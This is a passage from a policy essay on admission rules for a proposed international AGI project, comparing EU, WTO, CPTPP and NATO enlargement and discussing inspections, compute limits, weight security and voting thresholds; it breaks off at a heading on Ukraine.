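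A state that passed each test on the first attempt would become an associate in under four years, even if every answer came on the last day allowed. Montenegro has been negotiating with the European Union for more than 14 years, which would be far too long for a project whose technology changes every few months.

If the members miss a deadline on any of the first four steps, the state should move up automatically. If they refuse to move it up, they should have to name the test it failed and say what would satisfy them. A core state with a grievance about borders or history could pursue it elsewhere. North Macedonia would have fared much better under such a rule, though a determined government can usually find a test that its neighbour has arguably failed. The decision should therefore rest mainly on the inspectors' findings.

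The Compact could borrow reverse majority voting. If inspectors reported that a state had passed, or that it had broken the rules, their report would take effect unless a large majority of members rejected it. Admission to the core would remain an ordinary political decision.

Members receive benefits roughly in order of how easily the core can take them back, starting with the easiest. The core should be slowest to admit states to the top step, where they hold the weights, because a demoted state may have kept a copy and demotion would then only partly remove its access. A demoted state also needs a way to return, perhaps after six months of clean inspections, or it has nothing to gain by correcting its behaviour.

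The founding treaty should allow founders' votes to be suspended on the same terms as other members' votes, because once the Compact is running, a founder that expects to break the rules will not agree to the change.

### Candidates that are neither weak nor willing

The EU's leverage came largely from its size. In 2016 it accounted for almost three-quarters of the Western Balkans' trade, while the region supplied about 1 per cent of the EU's imports. Membership was popular in the region, and neither Russia nor China offered anything comparable. Many countries could be in a similar position towards the Compact, since they have no frontier developer and would like cheap access to good models, so staged admission should suit them fairly well.

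Staged admission would suit China badly. A country with its own frontier models gains less from access to someone else's, and giving up its programme would be a far bigger sacrifice than adopting a new competition law was for Slovakia. China would also know that leaving it outside would hurt the core too, because the core needs its restraint. The core's promise might be easier to believe than the EU's, because the core would badly want China to accept. But the reward would have to be very large, and China could compete with the Compact by offering other states API access to its own models.

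A candidate for a joint AGI project would also lose more than an EU candidate if the promise of membership failed. Better courts and a working competition authority are useful to a country even if it never joins the EU, but a state that stops its frontier training runs and is then vetoed has fallen behind its rivals and received little in return. A rival power would probably refuse to go first, and would want the core to accept inspections or limits at the same time. The EU's procedure does not provide for this, because it requires only the candidate to adopt the other side's rules.

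## Negotiating a rival's entry, as the WTO did with China

China was a powerful candidate for membership in the World Trade Organization, and it was hard to refuse because existing members wanted access to its market. They spent 15 years negotiating its terms of entry, which were stricter than those of any other member.

### Fifteen years of talks

In July 1986 China applied to resume its place in the GATT, the trade agreement that the WTO replaced in 1995. China had been a founding party, but the Nationalist government withdrew in 1950 after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan. A working party began examining the application in 1987 and, by the WTO's count, met 20 times under the GATT and 18 times under the WTO.

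The working party negotiated the rules that China would follow, while individual members bargained with China over tariffs and market access. China made 37 of these bilateral deals, according to AFP (2001). A WTO member generally has to offer its lowest tariff to all the others, so a cut that Japan won also benefited Canada. Each new deal could therefore only add to the concessions China had to make.

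Politics interrupted the talks twice. In May 1989 Chinese and American negotiators expected to finish by the end of the year, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Bilateral Agreement on China's Entry into the WTO*. In June the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, and the talks stopped until December. China then missed its target of becoming a founding member of the WTO.

The second break in the talks came in 1999. That April, Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington with an offer that Fewsmith (1999), in *China and the WTO*, calls better for American business than anyone had dared hope a few months earlier. President Clinton turned it down because his domestic advisers feared Congress would reject any deal without more protection for textiles and against surges of Chinese imports. American officials then published 17 pages of Zhu's concessions online, and critics in China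 called him a traitor. Clinton regretted turning down the offer within a week, but in May NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and China froze the talks. The two countries reached a deal on 15 November.

The EU agreed its own deal in May 2000, and Mexico signed the last one in September 2001. China joined on 11 December 2001.

Taiwan joined the WTO three weeks after China, which had insisted on entering first. Taiwan's working party had been due to finish one day after China's, according to USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Robert B. Zoellick Welcomes Developments on China's WTO Accession* (2001). The WTO admits any "separate customs territory" that controls its own external trade, so members could let Taiwan in without deciding whether it was a state. An AGI project could use similar wording to include Taiwan's chip industry, but China might again insist on entering first.

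### Why China accepted stricter terms

Fewsmith gives several reasons for China's change of position in early 1999. Zhu wanted foreign competition to force state-owned companies to reform. The Asian financial crisis had slowed the economy, and China needed exports and foreign investment. A new round of trade talks was about to start, so China could either help write the next set of rules or face stricter terms of entry later. Its leaders also worried that Taiwan might join first. Fewsmith acknowledges that some of this is guesswork about closed meetings.

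The United States could also press China through its annual review of China's normal trade status, which EBSCO's *United States and China Sign Trade Deal* describes as often acrimonious. In 2000 Congress agreed to make that status permanent once China joined the WTO.

China asked for all the special treatment that developing countries receive. Some members replied that its economy was too large and growing too fast, and proposed deciding case by case. They also put on record that China's commitments were "solely those of China", so that nobody could treat them as a precedent.

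China's accession terms were unlike any other country's. *“WTO-Plus” Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) compares them with those of the 15 other members that had joined since 1995, each of which signed a standard protocol of at most two pages. The main text of China's protocol ran to 11 pages and incorporated 143 paragraphs of the working party's report. The full set of legal documents came to about 800 pages, according to the EU (2001).

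Many of these duties went beyond the WTO's ordinary rules. Under the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), China had to answer other members' questions about its trade laws, normally within 30 days. It had to let almost any company import and export within three years. It also had to abolish most taxes on exports, which other members are generally free to charge.

WTO law sets no limit on what members may demand of an applicant. Some governments had already warned that such demands could create two classes of member, and Qin argued that rules written for a single country were incompatible with a system based on common rules. The Compact's founders would face the same objection if they drew up special terms for China. They could answer it more easily if they accepted most of those terms themselves.

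### Three special terms and their expiry dates

| Term | What other members could do | Expiry | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15 | Disregard Chinese prices when investigating dumping | December 2016 | A dispute about what had expired |
| Section 16 | Restrict a Chinese product if imports surged | December 2013 | The ordinary rules on import surges |
| Section 18 | Question China in special reviews | 2011 | The ordinary reviews of every member |

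Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than it costs at home. Suppose a Chinese company sells a bicycle for $80 abroad and $70 in China. Judged by those prices, it is not dumping. But if the Chinese government holds prices down, $70 is a poor measure of the bicycle's worth, so investigators may use the price in another country instead. If that price is $110, they will find a gap of $30 and can recommend a duty of up to 37.5 per cent of the export price. Section 15 allowed investigators to use another country's price unless the Chinese producers could show that market conditions prevailed in their industry.

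The clause that let other members disregard Chinese prices in anti-dumping cases expired after 15 years, but the rest of Section 15 did not. China argued that other members now had to use Chinese prices. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, a legal article, argues that the text never promised China automatic treatment as a market economy. China brought a case against the EU in December 2016 but suspended it in 2019 and let it lapse, so the WTO never settled the question. The drafters could have avoided much of this dispute by stating what would replace the clause.

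Section 16 gave members a quicker way to block Chinese imports. Under the ordinary rules, a government has to show "serious injury" to its industry and usually has to restrict imports from every country. Against China, it had to show only "material injury" and could restrict Chinese goods alone. The United States used this in 2009 to put tariffs on Chinese tyres for three years, starting at 35 per cent. China could retaliate only if a restriction lasted more than two years, or more than three if imports had risen in absolute terms.

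The Section 18 reviews took place every year for eight years, with a final one in the tenth. China had to supply information in advance, and the WTO's General Council could make recommendations, but a bad review carried no penalty.

The members chose all these dates before they knew how fast China would grow. China's share of world exports rose from 3.4 per cent in 1998 to about 12 per cent when Section 16, the protection against import surges, expired. The members therefore lost that protection when China was a much stronger competitor than when they wrote it.

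### Whether China kept its promises

China did cut its tariffs. The average tariff on most industrial products was due to fall from 25 per cent in 1997 to 8 per cent by January 2004, according to the US Department of Commerce. The average on all goods fell from 15.3 per cent in 2001 to 9.8 per cent in 2010. China had also made large cuts during the negotiations, including one from 23 to 17 per cent in October 1997 (China Daily).

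China's government says it reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and rules, and 190,000 local ones, to bring them into line with its WTO commitments. It has usually changed policies that WTO judges ruled against. After losing a case over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, it abolished its export quotas and taxes on them in 2015. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export some of these metals, citing national security.

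China sometimes complied very late. It had promised to open its market for card payments by 2006 and lost a WTO case over this in 2012, but no foreign card company got a licence to process domestic payments until 2020. Still, China's commerce ministry says the country has "fulfilled its promises to the WTO" (South China Morning Post, *China slams US ‘smear tactics’ in WTO assessment*), and that is a reasonable description of its record on tariffs.

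The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) takes a much harsher view. USTR (2025) calls China "the biggest challenge to the international trading system" and objects to its "state-directed, non-market approach". *USTR Report Criticizes WTO Compliance by China* (Finn, 2025) explains that USTR also alleges breaches of specific rules. But much of the complaint is about what other members expected. At China's 2024 trade review, USTR said members had expected China to embrace market principles and that those expectations "have not been realized". China had promised to let markets set most prices, but it had never promised to sell its state-owned companies or give up industrial planning.

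Neither government is a neutral judge. USTR represents American commercial interests, and China's commerce ministry has published its own annual report on American violations since 2023 (MOFCOM 2025).

The best recent evidence on subsidies comes from the OECD (2026), which tracked 525 of the world's largest industrial companies from 2005 to 2024. On average, the Chinese companies received three to eight times as much government support as those in OECD countries, depending on the region. The OECD linked subsidies to 60 per cent of the market share that expanding Chinese companies gained, compared with 22 per cent for all expanding companies.

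China's commerce ministry replied that the sample was biased and that the report ignored Chinese companies' scale, efficiency and technology, according to *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (2026). In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo (2026) examine more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and argue that profits, internal cash and share sales, rather than cheap credit, increasingly drive the newer industries. This may well be true without contradicting the OECD, since a company's profits today can result from subsidies it received ten years ago.

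Large subsidies do not necessarily break WTO rules. The protocol required China to end subsidies that depended on exporting or on using local goods, which the WTO bans for all members. Members can challenge most other subsidies only by showing that they cause harm. The protocol made it easier to challenge subsidies that state-owned companies received, but was much less clear about cheap loans or steel that those companies supplied to others. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that state ownership alone did not make a company a "public body", which made it harder to treat the company's cheap supplies as subsidies.

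In the protocol, China promised not to require companies to hand over technology in return for permission to import or invest. American officials say that Chinese officials now press for technology informally, often through a local partner, and that companies are afraid to complain. If so, the obligation was clear enough but almost impossible to enforce, because nobody put the demands in writing.

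China seems to have kept most of the promises other governments could easily check. Stricter wording might have limited some subsidies, but it is much less likely that any wording would have produced the market economy American officials hoped for. Zhu's generation of leaders wanted foreign competition to reform the state sector, but later leaders wanted a stronger state sector.

### What a rival should do before it joins

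China carried out many of its commitments after it joined. The key ones took effect in stages up to December 2006, according to USTR's *2011 Report To Congress On China's WTO Compliance* (2011). The delay was tolerable because foreign exporters who lost some sales to a late tariff cut could start selling once the cut arrived. If a new core member of the Compact received the weights in January but did not secure its data centres until June, a thief could copy the weights in March. A new core member therefore has to have every security measure in place before it receives the weights.

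Since China would probably refuse to go first, the Compact could proceed in matching steps. China and the core would each admit inspectors to one large data centre, then declare all their chips, then accept monitoring of large training runs. If either side cheated early, the other would not have lost much. WTO members did not need such an exchange, because most had already opened their markets.

The core states would also need to know which terms they could accept before inviting an offer. Clinton's refusal and the published list of concessions weakened the Chinese leaders who most wanted a deal. A Chinese leader who offered to stop frontier training and was refused because of a dispute in Congress might not survive politically to make a second offer. Legislatures in the core states should approve the main terms in advance, and negotiators should keep the other side's concessions secret until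 both sides have signed.

### Obligations and reviews that last

The Compact should set precise obligations, such as its compute limit, that resemble a tariff more than a promise to become a market economy. Even so, a state can obey a precise rule and still defeat its purpose. When WTO rules did not prohibit subsidies that hurt foreign steelmakers, the steelmakers' governments could respond with extra duties. But if better algorithms let a state build a dangerous model below the compute limit, changing the limit later would not remove the model. The Compact's members should therefore agree on a procedure for revising the limit before a rival joins and gains a say in any change. China can now block new WTO rules on subsidies because members normally adopt rules by consensus.

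Reviews should continue until the risk ends, rather than expire on a fixed date. For example, inspections could continue for as long as a state had enough chips to perform 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, currently about 80,000 H100-class chips. This chip count would have to fall as chips and algorithms improved.

That test would not be enough for a state that had held the weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Such a state could leave the project, give up most of its chips and still use a hidden copy. Inspections would have to continue at least until the model was obsolete.

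The United States kept reviewing China after the WTO's special reviews ended. Its latest annual assessment is USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), and USTR asked the public in August 2026 for evidence for the next one (*Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing*, 2026). But China has no reason to accept a verdict from its main rival. The Compact would do better to keep a joint inspectorate than to let it lapse and leave each government to publish accusations.

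### How much leverage survives entry

Before China joined the WTO in December 2001, a member that wanted something from China could withhold its agreement to China's entry. Afterwards, it mostly had to bring a case through the WTO's dispute system. The United States, the EU and Japan filed complaints about China's rare-earth export quotas in March 2012, and China abolished the quotas in January 2015. If a country loses a case and still doesn't comply, the winner may impose extra tariffs roughly equal in value to its continuing losses, but it normally gets no compensation for losses it suffered while waiting.

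Enforcement also depends on having judges. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so founders as well as newcomers can weaken enforcement. The Compact's inspectors and arbitrators should therefore stay in office until the members agree on their replacements.

Trade rules assume that money or tariffs can make up for a breach. WTO members can lawfully withdraw a tariff concession if they negotiate compensation, as Qin notes. Compensation does not work for stolen model weights. Suppose a stolen copy is worth $500 billion to a state, and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the theft. A deposit that the state forfeits if caught would have to exceed $625 billion to make stealing unprofitable on average. Few governments could pay that, and the core would still not get the weights back. If it admits a rival,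 the core should therefore rely on benefits it can stop, such as remote access, and hand over only a piece of the decryption key, not a usable copy of the weights.

Joining the Compact would weaken China's position because it would have to stop frontier training, whereas joining the WTO strengthened it by giving China legal rights while letting it keep its factories. China would probably insist on keeping its chips and research teams, under inspection, so that it could resume training if the core broke its promises. The core would dislike this because China could also resume for other reasons, but without that option China would have little reason to sign.

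## Deciding who may admit, as the CPTPP must with China and Taiwan

Taiwan joined the WTO within three weeks of China. In September 2021 both applied to join a smaller trade agreement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). More than five years later, its members have not agreed to start negotiating with either.

The CPTPP's members are Australia, Britain, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore and Vietnam. AsiaOne's *Pacific trade bloc, ASEAN meet in Vietnam* (2026) reports that the United States led an earlier version of the pact, which many people saw as a counterweight to China, before President Trump withdrew in his first term. The remaining countries intended the agreement to grow, according to Global Affairs Canada's *United Kingdom’s Accession to the CPTPP* (2026). Taiwan is eligible because separate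 customs territories can apply as well as states, as at the WTO.

### From request to membership

An applicant sends a formal request, and the CPTPP Commission, on which every member sits, decides whether to open negotiations. If it agrees, it sets up a working group chaired by one member. The group checks how the applicant will comply with the existing rules, and it negotiates access to the applicant's markets. The UK government's *Joint ministerial statement on Costa Rica’s accession process to the CPTPP* (2026) reports such a compliance check for Costa Rica. The Commission then approves the terms, the applicant signs a protocol, and governments ratify it.

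The Commission decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop an application at any decision. RYT9's *CPTPP เดินหน้าขยายสมาชิก* (2026) reports that all members must agree before talks can begin.

In 2023 the CPTPP's members set out their criteria for applicants in the Auckland Principles. *爭取加入CPTPP根本就是一個假議題* (陳, 2026), a newspaper column, lists three requirements: an applicant must be willing and able to meet the agreement's high standards, have a good record of keeping its trade commitments, and have the consent of all the members. An applicant can work on its laws and its record, but the third requirement depends on the members, so meeting the first two does not guarantee admission.

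### Two applications in one week

China applied to join the CPTPP on 16 September 2021 and Taiwan on 22 September. China's foreign ministry immediately said it firmly opposed Taiwan's entry into any official agreement. Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, John Deng, said Taiwan's application would be at risk if China joined first.

The members were divided from the start. Japan welcomed Taiwan's application, while the Japanese finance minister doubted China could meet the standards. Malaysia and Singapore welcomed China's interest. Australia, whose exports China was restricting at the time, wanted Chinese ministers to talk to their Australian counterparts first. More recently Vietnam, which chairs the Commission in 2026, has publicly supported China's entry, according to 陳.

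Taiwan probably has the better case on standards. China would have to accept rules on state-owned companies, labour rights and data flows that conflict with how it governs now, and other governments dispute its record at the WTO. *歐江安：台灣具備加入CPTPP的能力、能為印太建構更安全供應鏈* (高, 2026) reports that Taiwan's representative in New Zealand argued in September that Taiwan is already able to join and would help members build safer supply chains. Taiwan also removed one likely objection in 2022 by easing its ban on food from the area around Fukushima, Japan. But 陳, who is hostile to Taiwan's government, fairly asks whether that government would open its market to Chinese electric cars and telecoms equipment, as it might have to if both joined.

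Taiwan's difficulty is mostly political. Michael Reilly, a former British representative in Taipei, thinks members will not put much effort into Taiwan's case unless they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, including economic coercion by Beijing. In Newtalk's *台灣申入CPTPP 專家：爭取海外支持也需確保國內共識* (2026), Reilly adds that members have more urgent problems and trade too little with Taiwan to justify the risk. On 1 December, 胡 (2026), in *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP 陳明祺：台灣能做出貢獻*, relayed a similar account from Japan's Mainichi newspaper, which described China as the obstacle to Taiwan's entry.

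### The applicants who went ahead

| Applicant | Applied | Members agreed to negotiate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | February 2021 | June 2021 | Member since December 2024 |
| China | September 2021 | No decision | Waiting |
| Taiwan | September 2021 | No decision | Waiting |
| Ecuador | December 2021 | No decision | Waiting |
| Costa Rica | August 2022 | November 2024 | Completed the talks, then refused to sign |
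| Uruguay | December 2022 | November 2025 | Negotiating |
| Indonesia | September 2024 | November 2026 | About to negotiate |
| Philippines and UAE | 2025 | November 2026 | About to negotiate |

Ukraine is also waiting, according to La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan para unirse*. Neither Ukraine nor Ecuador has a dispute like the one between China and Taiwan, so rivalry with another applicant is not the only reason for delay.

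The members now choose candidates more systematically. In November 2025 they identified the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia as being in line with the Auckland Principles (DFAT's *CPTPP Joint Ministerial Statement*, 2026), but added that starting the process was "not a guarantee of membership" (PortCalls' *CPTPP members acknowledge PH application, talks to start in 2026*). In June 2026 they opened preparatory discussions with all three, a stage that the US-ASEAN Business Council's *CPTPP Opens Preparatory Accession Talks with the Philippines, Indonesia and the UAE* (2026) describes as new for the bloc. They set up the three working groups in Hanoi on 27 November. Britain will chair the talks with the Philippines, Australia those with Indonesia and New Zealand those with the Emirates, according to Business Quarter's *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks* (2026).

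Britain's entry shows how members can limit the harm from one slow government. *UK secures full access to CPTPP* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the agreement took effect between Britain and the first members to ratify in December 2024, but with Mexico only in June 2026 and with Canada on 1 September. British and Canadian exporters waited more than 20 months because of Canada's delay, but Britain could still trade with Japan on the new terms. The Compact could similarly let a core state that distrusted a new associate refuse to sell it chips while the other four went ahead. This approach would not work for model weights, because a copy from any one member would give the associate all of them.

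Costa Rica had reached the last step of accession when it finished its talks in May 2026, two days before a new president took office. On 28 October that president dismissed the trade minister and ordered officials to shelve the pact, according to The Rio Times' *Costa Rica Fires Minister Over Pacific Pact* (2026). Urías (2026), in *Claves para entender el motivo por el que Costa Rica rechazó adherirse*, reports that other treaties already covered almost all the country's exports, so the government saw little to gain. Newtalk also mentions strong opposition from farmers. An AGI project that took four years to process an application would risk the same outcome, because the government that applied might leave office before it could sign.

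### What consensus allows

Because the CPTPP's members decide by consensus, they can avoid refusing an applicant by never making a decision. None of them has had to vote against China, which might retaliate, or explain to Taiwan which standard it fails. This has probably helped keep the group together, but it is worse for the applicants than a refusal with reasons, because they do not know what to change or even which governments object.

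Consensus also lets whichever of China and Taiwan joins first block the other indefinitely. China therefore has a strong reason to stop members from opening talks with Taiwan at all. A member willing to admit both may do nothing, since helping one applicant could shut out the other.

Admitting China and Taiwan at about the same time would solve this if both sides accepted it. 陳 imagines China and Vietnam proposing that the two join a month apart, similar to how they joined the WTO, with Taiwan applying as "China Taiwan" instead of as the separate customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. Taiwan's government would find that name very hard to accept. Members can also help an applicant without deciding on its application. Britain signed a trade partnership with Taiwan in 2023 and added agreements on digital trade, investment and energy in 2025, which Reilly regards as a stepping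 stone to the CPTPP.

Unanimity gets harder as a group grows. If each of the 12 members had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to an applicant, the chance that nobody objected would be only 28 per cent, while the chance of at least eight votes in favour would be more than 99 per cent. Real objections are not independent, because one powerful country may be pressing several members at once. But to block an applicant, that country would need to win over only one member under unanimity and five under a two-thirds rule. The members seem worried about such pressure, since in Hanoi they also agreed on a platform for cooperating against economic coercion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026).

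### Who could decide in Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, states in good standing 10 per cent and later buyers 23 per cent. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes. With 67 per cent, the founders could pass one even if every other shareholder opposed it, but their margin would be only a third of a percentage point, so they would lose if one of the eight with an average share voted against it.

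That calculation gives every share a vote, but the draft treaty gives companies no votes. The treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for outsiders in good standing, so the 10 per cent reserved for those states probably carries no votes either. The next table shows what happens as shares are excluded from the count.

| Shares that vote | US share of votes | All founders' share | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
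|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the 10% reserved for states in good standing | 58% | 74% | No |
| As above, with companies holding 12 of the 23 points on sale | 67% (exactly two-thirds) | 86% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 78% | 100% | Yes |

The last row may describe the project's first years. If unsold shares carry no votes, the founders hold all the votes at the start, and the United States alone holds more than two-thirds. It would keep more than two-thirds until other governments had bought about 11 points of the shares on sale. Under the draft treaty, it could therefore decide alone whether to exclude the first applicants. The separate founders' vote in Forethought's main proposal would prevent this, so the founders should restore it to the treaty.

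The list of major decisions includes excluding a willing applicant but not admitting one. This suggests that willing applicants are admitted by default, although no clause makes that explicit.

If that reading is right, the rule is nearly the reverse of the CPTPP's. If China applied and the United States wanted to exclude it, but Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands wanted to admit it, those four could defeat the exclusion with the founders' vote in place. China could not then keep Taiwan out by itself, because even if it had bought all 23 points on sale, it would have only about a quarter of the votes. This would remove the veto that stops CPTPP members from choosing between the two.

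There may be another way to keep an applicant waiting, though. A state joins by buying shares, and the timing and price of share sales are not on the list of major decisions. The United States could presumably set both with its simple majority. It could then keep out an unwelcome state without a vote to exclude it, by offering no shares for sale. That state would be in much the same position as Taiwan with the CPTPP. To prevent this, the treaty would need fixed sale dates, a price formula and some shares reserved for qualified applicants.

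### A rule for each tier of the Compact

Automatic entry suits the Compact's outermost tier. Once inspectors certify that a government has kept the compute limit and met the other conditions, the government becomes a non-member in good standing without a vote. The core could not reject a hostile government that passed, but it wants hostile governments to submit to inspection. This rule moves the political pressure onto the inspectors, who would need secure jobs and a duty to publish their findings.

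Automatic entry works less well for associates. They buy chips and send engineers to test models, so someone has to judge whether their laws work in practice. An independent admissions panel could do this, relying on reports from the inspectors and from the outside regulators who examine a candidate's laws. It might have seven members serving single six-year terms, with no more than three from core states. Its decision would stand unless four of the five core states overturned it within 60 days.

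The panel's main advantage is that no government has to vote for a controversial applicant. Vietnam or Chile could truthfully tell Beijing that it had not admitted Taiwan. However, governments would still choose the panellists, and a powerful state could pressure a panellist's home country. The panel would have to give written reasons, which would make it harder for a panellist to oppose an applicant simply because a powerful neighbour objected.

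No government is likely to let a panel decide who receives the weights. There is a good reason to require unanimity for that decision, because one careless member could lose the weights for everybody. But unanimity would let a core state block a candidate over a dispute about a border or a minority language, as EU members have done. Requiring four of the five core states would be a reasonable compromise, and the Compact already requires that many to decrypt a new model. The outvoted state would have to share its most valuable secret with a partner it did not trust, and it might leave. Founders who consider that worse than an occasional unfair veto should require unanimity for the core tier only.

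To deal with rival applicants, the charter should also bar new members, at every level where members vote, from voting on applications that were already pending when they joined. If the CPTPP had adopted this rule before China and Taiwan applied in September 2021, whichever joined first could not have blocked the other, and members would have had one less reason to leave both applications pending. The charter could also open every tier to any territory that controls its own data centres and chip exports, which would cover Taiwan without settling its status.

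China could still refuse to join any project that included Taiwan. The core would then have to choose between cooperation with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and cooperation with China, the rival it most wants to restrain. A voting rule cannot make that choice easier. The core could offer Taiwan an associate's benefits and inspections through a separate agreement, without a seat, but Taiwan might reasonably ask for more in return for its chips.

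## Keeping an open-door promise credible, as NATO has tried to

NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, promised Georgia and Ukraine membership in 2008, whereas the CPTPP's members never promised China or Taiwan a place. NATO has since admitted six other countries but not Georgia or Ukraine, and Russia has invaded both.

### What Article 10 permits

Under Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, quoted in *NATO In The 21st Century*, the members "may, by unanimous agreement, invite any other European state" that can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the area's security. NATO calls this its "open door policy", but a country that meets every condition still has no right to join.

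After NATO invites a country to join, each member has to ratify the accession under its own laws. In the United States this takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while Britain needs no formal parliamentary vote, according to NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024).

Even a court ruling may not help an applicant. In 1995 Greece agreed not to obstruct North Macedonia's entry to international organisations under a provisional name. In 2008 it blocked the country's invitation to join NATO, over the same name dispute that held up its EU talks. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken the agreement, but North Macedonia still had to change its name before it could join.

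The members have good reason to keep this freedom. Article 5 of the treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, so admitting a country could mean going to war for it.

### Three steps towards membership

In January 1994 NATO's leaders said they "expect and would welcome" expansion to the democracies to their east. They were not ready to name countries or dates, partly because they did not want to antagonise Russia. Instead, they offered the Partnership for Peace to former communist states and neutral ones such as Sweden. Partners agreed to be open about their defence plans and budgets, work towards democratic control of their armed forces, and prepare for joint peacekeeping. In return, they could train and plan with NATO. NATO also promised to consult any active partner that saw a direct threat to its security, but did not promise to defend it.

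The 1995 Study on NATO Enlargement set out what members would expect of a candidate country: a working democracy and market economy, fair treatment of minorities, civilian control of its armed forces, and the ability and will to contribute to NATO's operations. Candidates also had to settle any territorial disputes peacefully, and members would consider unresolved disputes when deciding whom to invite. The study stressed that there was no fixed list of criteria, so members could still refuse a country that met all these expectations.

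The Membership Action Plan followed in 1999. Each participant wrote a yearly programme of reforms covering its politics and economy, armed forces, budget, laws and handling of secrets. NATO then reviewed each one's progress and gave advice. The plan was much more detailed than the 1995 study, but it still set no deadline and did not guarantee membership.

These steps therefore required more and more work from candidates but withheld what they most wanted, the protection of Article 5, until the end. Many candidates persisted anyway because that protection was so valuable.

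### Who got in and how long it took

| Country | Started an action plan | Joined NATO | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | Joined before plans existed | March 1999 | 5 years from joining the Partnership |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | April 1999 | March 2004 | 5 years from starting a plan |
| Albania | April 1999 | April 2009 | 10 years |
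| Croatia | May 2002 | April 2009 | 7 years |
| Montenegro | December 2009 | June 2017 | 7½ years |
| North Macedonia | April 1999 | March 2020 | 21 years |
| Finland | Never | April 2023 | 11 months from applying |
| Sweden | Never | March 2024 | 22 months from applying |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Invited in April 2010 | Not a member | |
| Georgia, Ukraine | Never | Not members | |

Sixteen of the 34 countries that have joined the Partnership for Peace are now in NATO. Of the other 18, only Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine have declared that they want to join. Several of the rest are neutral by choice, and most of Central Asia cannot qualify because it is outside Europe. NATO's record is good, although some countries may not have asked to join because they expected a refusal.

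Finland and Sweden applied on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They finished accession talks on 4 July, and NATO members signed their accession protocols the next day. NATO did not require them to complete an action plan first. They were stable democracies with modern armed forces that had trained with NATO for decades, so they would have learned little from one. But the speed also shows that members will skip the usual steps for a country they want to admit.

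Every NATO member still had to approve each accession, however. Turkey delayed Finland and Sweden, mainly over their treatment of Kurdish groups, and Hungary delayed them too. Sweden waited 11 months longer than Finland, for reasons that had little to do with its fitness to join.

Bosnia shows how a condition can delay a divided country's accession. In 2010 NATO invited Bosnia to join the action plan but would not accept its first yearly programme until the country had registered military property, such as barracks, as belonging to the state. Leaders of Bosnia's Serb-run region resisted. In 2018 NATO agreed to accept the programme anyway, while insisting that registration remained essential. This relaxed the test for starting the plan but did not bring membership much closer.

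### The promise made in Bucharest

At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, President George W. Bush wanted to give Georgia and Ukraine action plans. Christian Today's *NATO promises Ukraine and Georgia entry one day* reports that Germany, France and some smaller members resisted because they thought neither country was ready and the move could antagonise Russia.

The leaders compromised on a sentence that in one respect went further than Bush had asked: "We agreed today that these countries will become members of NATO." The passage, reproduced in Civil.ge's *What NATO Summit Declaration Says on Georgia*, describes an action plan as the next step but does not grant one. At a review planned for December, the foreign ministers offered both countries yearly reform programmes and left the question of action plans open.

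People immediately disagreed about what the sentence meant. The secretary-general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, denied that it left any doubt, according to The Moscow Times' *NATO Deal Built on Ambiguity*. Another NATO official called it a perfect compromise because "everyone goes home happy". A member of the Russian delegation was also pleased to find that Russia had partners in Europe who would listen to it. Reuters' *Bucharest declaration* describes the text as papering over the split between Washington and the two European governments.

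### Whether the promise left them exposed

Critics argue that the promise to Georgia and Ukraine alarmed Russia but did nothing to deter it, since NATO defends only members. It also gave Russia a reason to act before they joined. Because territorial disputes count against a candidate, Russia could make either country harder to admit by occupying some of its land. Four months after the summit, Russia fought a five-day war with Georgia and then recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent. It seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

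One reply is that NATO should have granted the action plans, because refusing them led Russia to think the alliance was not serious. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, made much the same complaint in April 2022, when he invited Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy, the German and French leaders at Bucharest, to visit Bucha, where Russian troops had killed hundreds of civilians. Merkel answered in her 2024 memoir that it was an illusion to think an action plan would have protected Ukraine or Georgia from Putin. She is right on that narrow point, because an action plan carried no defence guarantee and no country had completed one in less than about five years. A plan might still have made Russia more cautious, but there is no way to test this.

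Another reply is that the wars had other causes. Russia had kept troops in Georgia's breakaway regions since the early 1990s. In 2010 Ukraine adopted a law that ruled out joining any military alliance, and the law was still in force when Russia took Crimea in 2014. The Bucharest promise is therefore a poor explanation for that attack. It could have had more influence in 2008, when it was new, and in 2022, when joining NATO was again Ukraine's official goal.

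The promise was probably not the main cause of any of these wars. But if it increased the danger to Georgia and Ukraine even slightly, it did so without giving them any means of protecting themselves.

### Ukraine in December 2026

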